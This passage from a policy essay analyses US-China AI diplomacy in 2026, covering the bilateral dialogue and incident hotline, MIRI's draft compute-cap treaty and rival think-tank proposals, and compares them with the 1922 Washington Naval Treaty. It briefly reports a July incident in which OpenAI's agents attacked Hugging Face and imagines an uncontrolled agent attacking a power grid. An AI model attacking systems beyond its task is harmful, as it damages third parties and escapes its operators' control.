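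Amodei's language can't have helped. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after being called "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci thinks the arguments for export controls may be sound, but that opening a proposed partnership with them sacrifices political flexibility for material leverage. He would talk about mutual vulnerability instead, because countries may find it easier to agree on what they all stand to lose.

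A gentler essay would probably have drawn gentler replies, but it's much less clear that the answer would have been different, since Lee's question would still apply. Amodei did present his plan as a matter of safety, and he used the phrase "race to the top," his name for his company's strategy. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called in May for a "race to the top" on safety, but the shared phrase did not make the chip controls acceptable.

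### The dialogue from Beijing to Shenzhen

The official talks began well before Amodei's essay. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing went ahead with the talks even though Bessent also said they were possible because the United States was in the lead, rather than presenting them as a matter of mutual safety.

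Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, though Beijing never confirmed that timetable. By 21 September, a few days before the Washington summit, the two sides were talking. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade and economic issues. Beijing was discussing AI with officials who were also discussing tariffs, so it may have valued the AI talks partly as part of a larger bargain.

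The Washington summit produced two names for the dialogue, along with the incident channel. Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen, for an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips.

The two governments described the AI results differently at each summit. The American wording from September comes from Berkowitz, and the Chinese wording comes from The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). For Shenzhen, Rediff (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

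| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" on AI and an intergovernmental dialogue, with no details of its scope |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a term on which both sides had agreed | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans always take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

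Beijing expressed respect for Washington's use of "super intelligence" but kept saying "AI". This was a good way to limit the political damage to both governments, because neither had to adopt the other's term or publicly object to it. Using two names for one dialogue does no harm, but the same approach would fail for a compute limit, because both governments have to interpret the number the same way.

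### The incident channel and the November talks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

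If an AI agent that nobody controls attacks a Chinese power grid from American servers, Beijing needs to know quickly that Washington didn't order it, and a channel like this could carry that message. An honest record of accidents might also persuade each side that the other's fears are real, and the race model suggests that this would do more to stop a laggard from sprinting than taking away its chips. But how much the channel helps depends on what governments choose to report. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If each government decides for itself what counts as serious, it can keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass it most.

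It is also unclear whether officials held the round of AI talks due in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on the 11th, citing Bessent, that the US and China had launched the dialogue, but on the 17th EconoTimes still described the talks as due. The results reported from Shenzhen two days later, the statements about human control, came from the meeting between Trump and Xi.

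Those statements differ more than they seem to. According to Rediff, Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These two limits do not quite match, because a ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming drone without human approval would break the first but might not count as a major military action. Xinhua's version does not mention the armed forces. It reports Xi saying that China and the United States should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a goal that no government would oppose.

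In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a more precise agreement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It followed AI talks in May of that year, the last formal discussion of AI risks between the two governments until 2026. Neither country gave up much, because the agreement covers one decision that heads of state would want to keep for themselves anyway. Bessent's version extends from nuclear weapons to all military decisions, but it is only a spoken understanding, and Beijing could disown it without contradicting anything it has published.

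### The conditions that Chinese scholars set

Around the time of the May summit, several Chinese scholars set out what they wanted from talks with Washington. They don't speak for the government, but they help shape the debate in China. Their conditions are useful evidence because they predate Amodei's essay by four months, so nobody can have invented them to justify rejecting it. The accounts below come from *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

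Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who later questioned Anthropic's motives, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She wanted the two countries to work on narrow issues where both clearly face the same risk. Her examples included technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

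Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the 2024 nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and writing more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to find "red lines" that both could accept. The Shenzhen understanding, at least as Bessent described it, still included only those two countries, and it covered many more decisions without giving further detail about any of them.

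Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai came closest to describing why compliance would be politically difficult. She wanted cooperation to be reciprocal, and said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States defined alone. She also wanted to limit cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. She called for the Global South to take part in AI governance, which fits Beijing's general preference for working through the United Nations.

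Amodei's plan does badly against these conditions. An American wrote it without China's involvement, and it included restrictions on Chinese access to foreign data centres, much like what Cai had warned about. The dialogue does better. It is narrow and, on paper, reciprocal, and it includes an incident channel and exchanges on testing, both of which are on Xiao's list. It fails only Cai's demand for openness, because private talks between two powers are the kind of closed club she objected to. Beijing accepted it anyway, so China may be willing to compromise on openness, at least for talks.

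### Framing or substance?

Cai's first two conditions are mainly about substance. A reciprocal agreement differs from a one-sided one in what each party has to do, however the parties describe it. This is the basic problem with reading the two September approaches as a test of framing. They differed in at least four other ways:

- Amodei runs a company and could not bind the United States to anything, while the dialogue came from a president.
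- His plan led towards limits on AI development, whereas the dialogue only required China to talk and to send warnings.
- He wanted to make chip denial part of the plan. The dialogue left the chip controls alone, and Washington was still restricting advanced chips when the leaders met in Shenzhen.
- China got other things from the summits. Ng lists a tariff reduction framework worth $30 billion and an extension of the trade truce to January 2027.

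Any one of these might be enough to explain the different responses. The illustrative numbers from the acceptance rule show how little work framing needs to do. The original offer had a security benefit of 4, a material cost of 4 and a political cost of 5. With no relief on offer, as in Amodei's plan, it comes to 4 − 4 − 5 = −5. Perfect wording that removed the political cost entirely would raise the total to zero, which is still not enough for Beijing to accept. (The harm from the chip controls does not count as a cost of accepting here, since China would suffer it either way.)

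If the dialogue has a security benefit of 1 and no material cost, Beijing accepts it as long as the political cost stays below 1. Framing could in principle decide the outcome, because the benefit is so small. A demand that China publicly adopt the term "super intelligence", for example, might have been enough to make Beijing refuse. But Bessent's remark in May about the American lead did not stop the talks, and neither did Trump's statement, the day after Amodei's essay, that "whoever wins AI wins". Either Beijing valued the dialogue at more than 1, or it doesn't much mind boastful language when nobody is asking it to give anything up.

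The timing further weakens the comparison. Beijing had agreed to a dialogue in principle in May, and the September talks were already in preparation when Amodei published his essay, so Beijing did not reject one approach and then decide to accept another. The quick change in tone does fit Weiss and Dafoe's findings on bluster. The foreign ministry had denounced the essay without promising to refuse anything, so it could welcome an agreement 11 days later without contradicting itself. Amodei did not see the two approaches as rivals either, and in a footnote to his November essay he applauded the White House for establishing the incident hotline.

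A proper test would need the same government to propose the same limit twice, once as protection for both countries and once as a way to hold China back. Washington has not offered Beijing any limit either way. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So the dialogue contains no limit at least partly because Trump did not want one, and Beijing has not yet had to say whether it would accept one from him.

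## A draft treaty with one computing limit for everyone

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty limiting AI, though no government has proposed such a limit to Beijing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a pact that the United States and China would lead together. The researchers believe that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, so their draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. Nearly every article binds both countries in the same words, which makes the draft useful for examining whether identical rules let a government accept limits without seeming to give in.

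### What both countries would give up

The central rule limits any new training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could retrain older models with up to 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would face no oversight. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Companies had already trained models above the cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By Schelling's reasoning, a cap above anything yet trained would have been easier to accept. But neither government would have to delete a model, and each leader could name a famous company on the other side that had to scale back.

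To get permission for a medium-sized training run, a company would have to show its code and training data to a new international agency. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A Chinese leader could truthfully call this equal treatment, since his inspectors would have the same power in California that American inspectors had in Hangzhou. An American president could make the same argument, but his opponents' slogan, that Beijing now holds a veto over American companies, would be more effective.

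The rules on chips are equally strict. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, consolidate them and submit a register of chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. According to an appendix, the smallest clusters are expected to take up to two years to find, so both governments would probably miss the deadline, and each could easily accuse the other of noncompliance.

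The register would be more awkward for Beijing than for Washington, because few American companies would have to declare anything comparable to smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Chinese owners would declare their clusters to their own government, which would have to list the chips in its register. The agency would then pass the register on to Washington, whose export rules the smugglers had broken. The article on registration includes no amnesty. Pauly described this fear that a concession will reveal something and provoke a new demand.

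A cap on computation would stop AI progress only temporarily, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, better AI chips and new ways of making them. Work on particular uses such as medicine or robotics would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research.

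An American president might have to defend these restrictions in court. American law already treats some privately produced nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and whether that violates the right to free speech remains unresolved. For China, the problem would be the ban on advances in chipmaking, which could stop Chinese companies partway through building an industry that the United States and its partners already have. It is unclear whether copying a process that Taiwanese factories already use would count as an advance. The new agency would decide, and Washington could veto its decision.

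### Who decides and who inspects

The draft gives China about as large a role in shared governance as any agreement could. An Executive Council would run the pact and, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The Council could act only when both countries agreed. It would appoint the head of the pact's agency, the Coalition Technical Body, whose decisions either country could veto. Other states could join and suggest amendments, but the two Council members could ignore their suggestions.

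This Council would meet Cai Cuihong's demand for reciprocity, though not her wish to include the Global South. The political difficulty in Washington is parity, because a president would have to explain why a country that trails the United States in AI should get half the votes.

Taiwan is a problem for Beijing because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the pact, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For that treaty, international inspectors visit Taiwan under a three-way arrangement that includes Washington. A Chinese leader would be reluctant to defend a second arrangement of that kind.

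Although the draft creates a new agency, it relies on mutual verification. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services, and the agency would have to pass everything it learned to both. Scher and colleagues think neither country would settle for less. They are probably right, but this means giving up the political cover of a neutral inspector, and the survey results on UN mediation do not apply here. Military data centres could get lighter checks, but the drafters worry that treating sites differently might look unfair, and each side might count the other's exemptions.

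Either country could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The host and the requesting country would both have to approve the inspection team.

These terms would make the inspections fairly easy to defend at home, but the Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion. Read literally, the draft lets China and the United States each block any inspection on its own territory. In the acceptance rule, that veto lowers the political cost P, but it also lowers the security benefit S.

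Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with satellites and informers. Each country would promise not to hide its facilities from the other's surveillance, and to offer asylum to people who report violations. They also considered paying informers, but noted that governments might see this as paying citizens to defect. The Chinese government, and possibly the US government, may see asylum in much the same way.

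### Punishing a violation and leaving the pact

A country that suspects a violation would first ask the other country for an explanation, which would be due within five days. If the answer did not satisfy it, the Council could order extra monitoring, make the violator hand over hardware, or call for sanctions. Here too, the consensus requirement would let the United States and China each block a ruling against itself.

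The draft also lets countries act alone. If a country had credible evidence that another was working towards superintelligence in breach of the pact, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as aggression. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the attacker could veto a finding that it had gone too far.

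This clause treats both countries alike, but neither leader could easily defend it at home. Each would be accepting that a rival could legally fire missiles at his country's data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act this way anyway once they understood the danger, and that saying so in the treaty strengthens deterrence. They may be right, but a government can quietly accept a risk that it could never agree to in writing. Schelling's advice to leave some demands vague seems apt here.

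A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. Scher and colleagues were thinking of cases such as North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons. The exit terms would also give China some assurance against a change of mind by the United States, which withdrew from a missile treaty of unlimited duration in 2019, citing Russian violations. But they would make signing harder, because a leader could not tell critics that the country was free to leave if the deal went badly.

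### What would happen to the chip controls

The draft contains no promise to lift American export controls, although one article would loosen the rules on chips. Sales of AI chips between members would need the agency's authorisation, with a presumption of approval. Under the text, however, no country is obliged to sell, so Washington could keep its own licence rules and refuse a sale that the agency had approved.

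Chipmaking equipment gets no such presumption. Each transfer would need the Council's consensus, after an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the pact. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. The United States would therefore keep a veto over the machines China needs most. In return, China could hold up equipment for a new factory in Arizona, because the rule also covers transfers within a country. Both leaders could call the rule equal, but it would affect China more because China still has to build its chipmaking industry.

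China could expect no relief from export controls before the pact came into force. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments act now to keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries and update export controls as the technology changes. They also sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Later, the two countries would exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance. Only then would they negotiate limits. China would not receive chips in return for verified restraint at any stage.

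### Equal words and unequal burdens

A single limit for everyone can still look unfair. Suppose state A plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and state B plans one a fifth as large, at 2 × 10²⁶. Negotiators could choose among several rules that treat the two states identically on paper.

| Rule | A gives up | B gives up | Gap afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 10²⁶ | 90% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
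| Cap of 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% | nothing | 2.5 to 1 |
| Both halve their plans | 50% | 50% | 5 to 1 |
| Freeze at planned levels | nothing | nothing | 5 to 1 |
| The draft's cap of 10²⁴ | 99.9% | 99.5% | 1 to 1 |

A cap of 10²⁶ would cut A's run by nine-tenths and erase its lead, and critics would tell A's leader that he had given away far more than B. The higher cap would bind only A, at least until B grows. A freeze would let both states keep everything they had planned, and it is probably the easiest rule to sell in A. But it would make a 5 to 1 gap permanent, and B's newspapers could call it containment without much exaggeration. Japan objected to its smaller naval quota in the 1920s on similar grounds. Halving both plans would keep the same 5 to 1 gap, though it sounds the fairest of all.

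People can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about which rule is equal. Some will compare what each state gives up, and others what each has left. Quek and Yeung's finding on relative gains suggests that the public in each country will notice whichever comparison favours the rival. A very low cap eases the problem a little, since both states lose almost everything they had planned, but it also increases the material losses for both.

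The draft's cap would leave the two countries level in new training, but most of its other rules work more like a freeze. Companies could keep running their existing models, so the country with better models would keep them while its rival could not train equally good ones. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may own. The Council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would tend to preserve any initial gap. That gap is large. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in the year as American firms.

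The research ban would take away the laggard's usual way of catching up, which is to develop better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, about a year and a half of progress would make up for a fivefold shortage of computing power. A clever laggard could hope to make that much progress if the research were legal.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". An American critic who made this complaint would mean the lead that the United States expected to build with future models. A Chinese critic could reply that the plan preserves the U.S. lead, meaning the models, chips and factories that exist now. Each leader could answer critics at home by pointing to the part of the treaty that favours his country, but the other country's public would hear that answer too.

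The drafters don't expect clever presentation to solve this. They concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to change that. In the acceptance rule, they are relying on S. With no relief, and with the original example's material cost of 4 and political cost of 5, S would have to exceed 9 before a government signed. The material cost of this pact would surely be higher than 4. A leader who was convinced of the danger would accept anyway, with little concern for embarrassment, so the design of the limit matters most for a leader who is only half convinced.

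### Pressure first, limits later

American analysts disagree about whether the United States should seek any such limit now. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, wrote before the May 2026 summit that the United States should wait. He thinks China would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. In his view, China will not accept or keep to meaningful limits as long as it believes it can catch up.

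He would therefore tighten the chip controls first, and close every loophole, until the American lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24. The two countries could talk about safety in the meantime, but not about the controls. He expects that if China were far behind and frightened of American AI, it would welcome a deal that put even modest limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

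The deal would do an American president very little political harm at home, because he could present it as the reward for toughness. It is close to the worst case for Beijing, which would be signing after a public pressure campaign and getting only modest American restraint and no chips in return. As in Schelling's example of North Vietnam, the pressure could make compliance more damaging. McGuire is in effect betting that pressure will raise S for Beijing faster than it raises P. That could happen, but the deal also has an assurance problem. If the United States were strong enough to punish China for cheating, China would have to wonder who would punish the United States for doing the same.

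McGuire's historical evidence does not quite support his advice. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that within nine months of it the two countries had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. He says the crisis gave leaders on both sides a visceral sense of responsibility. He considers waiting for a similar shock in AI, but rejects this as a gamble on a disaster.

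### Talks without demands

In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) object to treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They name McGuire as someone who does so, which is a little unfair, because their quotation joins two separate passages of his article and he had written that Trump's goal in Beijing should not be an agreement. Their case against bargaining doesn't depend on him, though.

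They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. The two sides would not trade concessions, and for now they would not even aim for shared norms. The proposal would also leave China's open-source models alone, because Beijing would see pressure on them as an indirect way to restrain its industry. The precedent they cite is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. As they read it, each leader already wanted humans to control those weapons, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

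Such talks do almost no political damage to either side, because a government can't surrender to a demand that nobody has made. The security benefit is also small, because if the experts found a danger that only a joint limit could contain, they would have to refer it to another forum.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, goes a bit further with an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its own security. Binding agreements would be a bonus. The two would still share some safety methods. For example, he would share a technique that made a rival's model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

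This gives both leaders a very good way to explain the rules to their publics. Xi could say that China regulates AI for Chinese reasons, which is already true of its mandatory registration and testing of models. An American president could say the same about American rules. Sheehan thinks officials who spend hours discussing a risk can usually tell whether the other side has thought about it seriously, and that this helps them predict what it will do. He doesn't ask either government to trust the other's word.

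Sheehan's approach suits measures that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, such as testing a model before release, but it suits a compute limit badly. A country that stops training at 10²⁴ FLOP while its rival continues weakens itself, so the limit may serve its national interest only if the rival stops too. Scher and colleagues similarly describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

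McGuire, the Brookings paper and Sheehan all reject trading chips for safety. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had also warned against any such deal, recalling the failed talks in Geneva two years earlier. The Americans had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. Sheehan adds that safety work takes sustained effort, and a government that does it as a grudging concession will do it badly. That may be true of research, but a compute limit depends less on enthusiasm because inspectors can check whether a government obeys it. All of these proposals rule out relief, so R is zero and phased relief drops off the list of design features.

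### Starting from Beijing's own terms

A more ambitious proposal came out in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged American officials to ask China outright whether it was open to slowing AI development. It suggested five results to aim for:

- a direct line for urgent AI safety concerns,
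- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI,
- a working group on slowing development,
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and
- a statement by both presidents.

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from the Chinese side. In a post that observers widely took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked Washington to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition, and to prove that "the rules are equally effective against its own companies" before asking China to restrict anything. If American officials built the agenda on that wording, Beijing could say that the talks had started from a Chinese principle. That should lower P in Beijing with almost no material concession from Washington, although an American president might not want to advertise where the phrase came from.

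The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already met most of the demand about its own companies. The government had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had agreed to a controlled release of one of its own. Illinois will require outside audits of the most advanced AI from 2028. Chinese open-source models were not subject to the new federal review. If Beijing wants proof of equal treatment, an American negotiator could offer these facts without conceding anything new.

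MIRI's draft does well on one of CCTV's conditions and badly on the other. Its inspectors would treat American and Chinese companies the same way. But its ban on research into better chips would heavily restrict technological competition, which Beijing wanted to keep separate from security. A compute limit without the chip research ban would be easier for Beijing to defend, but dangerous training runs would become easier to hide, since more efficient chips use less electricity.

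The proposal also includes a gentler way to raise S than McGuire's pressure. American officials would open with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and let the Chinese ask questions. This draws on a suggestion by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that honestly showing China what has gone wrong is a powerful way to influence it. The briefing would mainly embarrass the American side. Beijing probably fears American companies more than its own, so hearing about a danger from them would give it a reason to want limits on both.

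The Washington summit produced an incident channel and a plan for further talks, but no agreement to explore a slowdown. Bessent had already said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Given that reason, he could back a joint limit without contradicting himself if Beijing agreed to slow down. That would be harder for Trump, who called the whole effort a conspiracy a few days later.

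## The Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's smaller quota

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China the same cap on training runs. The limit Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 was harder to defend at home, because it openly ranked Japan below its two main rivals. The treaty covered capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan (60 per cent of the American quota), and 175,000 each to France and Italy.

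Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent, or 367,500 tons. That was 52,500 tons more than its quota, equal to one and a half ships at the treaty's maximum size of 35,000 tons. The quarrel over this seemingly small difference lasted 14 years because both navies had planned for the same war and made the same calculations. In Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada describes American plans to send a fleet across the Pacific and blockade Japan. Japanese intelligence gathered that the Americans needed a superiority of at least three to two for this. They would have had 1.67 to one with Japan at 60 per cent, which was enough, but only 1.43 to one with Japan at 70 per cent.

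### Why Tokyo accepted

Japan's chief delegate was Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister. He had designed Japan's building programme, but during the recession after the First World War he concluded that the country could not afford it. In February 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He thought national defence meant, above all, avoiding war with America.

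The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to stop building capital ships for ten years and to scrap many that the United States had or was building. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that he named the ships. The offer astonished Katō, who decided almost at once that Japan had to accept its main terms. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew the smallest quota Japan would accept.

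The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (Kanji from here on), objected furiously. He argued that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, so 70 per cent was already a concession. He called the proposal an "unequal treaty" dictated by the Americans, and cabled his dissent to Tokyo behind the minister's back. The minister told Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy. He had already secured the support of the government and of Tōgō Heihachirō, the country's most revered admiral. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, someone saw Kanji in tears, shouting that his war with America had begun.

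The minister could show the public that Japan had kept the *Mutsu*, its newest battleship, which the Americans had wanted scrapped. The public had helped to pay for it, and even schoolchildren had donated. In exchange, Japan scrapped more of its older ships, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018). By the treaty's tonnages, Japan's fleet then came to 301,320 tons against 525,850 for the United States. That was 57 per cent, which for the time being was slightly below the ratio Japan's navy already hated. Keeping a beloved ship was probably still a worthwhile way to limit the political damage of signing, since far more people in Japan knew of the *Mutsu* than could calculate the ratio.

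A ban on new fortifications was worth more militarily. Under Article XIX, the three big naval powers could not build new bases or strengthen existing ones on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam, where an American fleet would have needed to refuel and repair, but not Hawaii. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several of its outlying islands. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) calls Article XIX compensation for the "inferior" ratio. The minister thought limiting American bases mattered more than haggling over fleet ratios. He had a good case, because the three-to-two calculation assumed that the American fleet would arrive ready to fight, which was much less likely without a strong base in the western Pacific.

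The Americans also gave up a great deal, since they had to scrap 30 capital ships, built or planned, compared with 23 for Britain and 17 for Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says the minister recognised that mutual cuts would make the American fleet less of a threat. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, drew the same conclusion from seeing Detroit's car factories and the Texas oilfields. He thought the ratio suited Japan because the treaty held back countries that could otherwise build much faster.

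The treaty also involved no foreign inspectors. Instead, each government had to give the others the names, dates and dimensions of its replacement ships. The lack of inspections spared Japan's navy one possible humiliation, but it meant that the treaty relied on honest reporting and on battleships being hard to hide.

### The political cost grew

In the acceptance rule, a government weighs the political damage P once, when it decides whether to sign, but Japan's governments continued to suffer it after signing. The cuts that followed the treaty shrank the Naval Academy's 1922 entry to less than a fifth of the previous year's. According to Asada, three of the young officers involved in the attack of 15 May 1932, which killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, came from the classes most affected by these cuts.

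The minister died in August 1923, and nobody else in the navy had the authority to silence Kanji's followers. A new defence policy that year had already made the United States the main hypothetical enemy and described a clash as inevitable. Kanji later took command of the fleet and ordered dangerous night exercises to make up for the missing ships. Four cruisers collided during one of these exercises in August 1927, causing 120 casualties. Kanji told his commanders that the navy had put all its energy into such drills since accepting the ratio.

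The treaty had set no total for smaller warships. When the powers met at Geneva in 1927 to discuss them, Japan's delegates worked out a compromise with the British that would have given Japan 68.7 per cent overall, 1.3 points short of the navy's demand. The delegates warned Tokyo that if they refused American terms, the world would blame Japan for the collapse of the conference, and if they yielded, the public would see "surrender under American pressure". Tokyo told them to withdraw the compromise. The conference failed because the Americans and British could not agree about cruisers, so Japan's government did not have to choose between refusing and yielding.

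Japan did have to choose in London in 1930. The new treaty gave it a little over 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. Even parity caused offence because it meant giving up a lead. Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016) explains that Japan had 77,900 tons of submarines to America's 52,700. The overall ratio was within a fraction of a percentage point of 70 per cent, much closer to the navy's demand than the 1922 ratio, but the reaction was much worse.

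According to the National Diet Library's *How to Use Historical Records*, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed through ratification of the 1930 London Naval Treaty against the opposition of Kato Kanji, chief of the Navy General Staff. Opponents accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces, which turned a dispute about cruisers into one about the constitution. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates demanded an equal ceiling for all three navies, failed to get it, and walked out of the last conference in January 1936.

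### Why Japan left

Oh (2025) summarises work by Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee, who blame the ranking. They argue that a rising power becomes more defiant when it meets a fixed racial hierarchy or unfair procedures. The Geneva episode supports them. The 70 percent figure had become a test of whether Japan could be pushed around, even though 1.3 percentage points seem unlikely to have decided a war. But resentment does not explain the timing of Japan's exit well, because Kanji was as angry in 1922 as he ever became, and Japan stayed in the treaty for 12 more years.

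Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, puts more weight on strategy and institutions. He argues that leaving was rational for the navy because, by the standards it had to apply, arms control endangered national security by the mid-1930s. In his account, civilian leaders should have put diplomacy first, but decades-old defects in Japan's system of government let the navy prevail. This explanation fits the dates better, since Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, making conflict with the United States more likely, and the politicians who might have restrained the navy were losing power, with some of them assassinated.

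Weak verification explains the least about the treaty's collapse. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, Ernest May recalls that sceptics in the early Cold War cited the naval treaties as proof that arms control needs strict enforcement. There was certainly cheating, and Italy built cruisers and battleships well over the limits and misreported their weight. But Japan ended its obligations by giving formal notice. Inspectors would have caught the Italians, but their presence might also have made Kanji's case easier to argue in Tokyo.

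Japan probably left the treaty because its aims had changed and civilian control of the military was weak, with the ratio giving the treaty's opponents their argument. A naval officer who wanted a war plan, a budget or a new cabinet could always say he was asking for equality.

### "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything"

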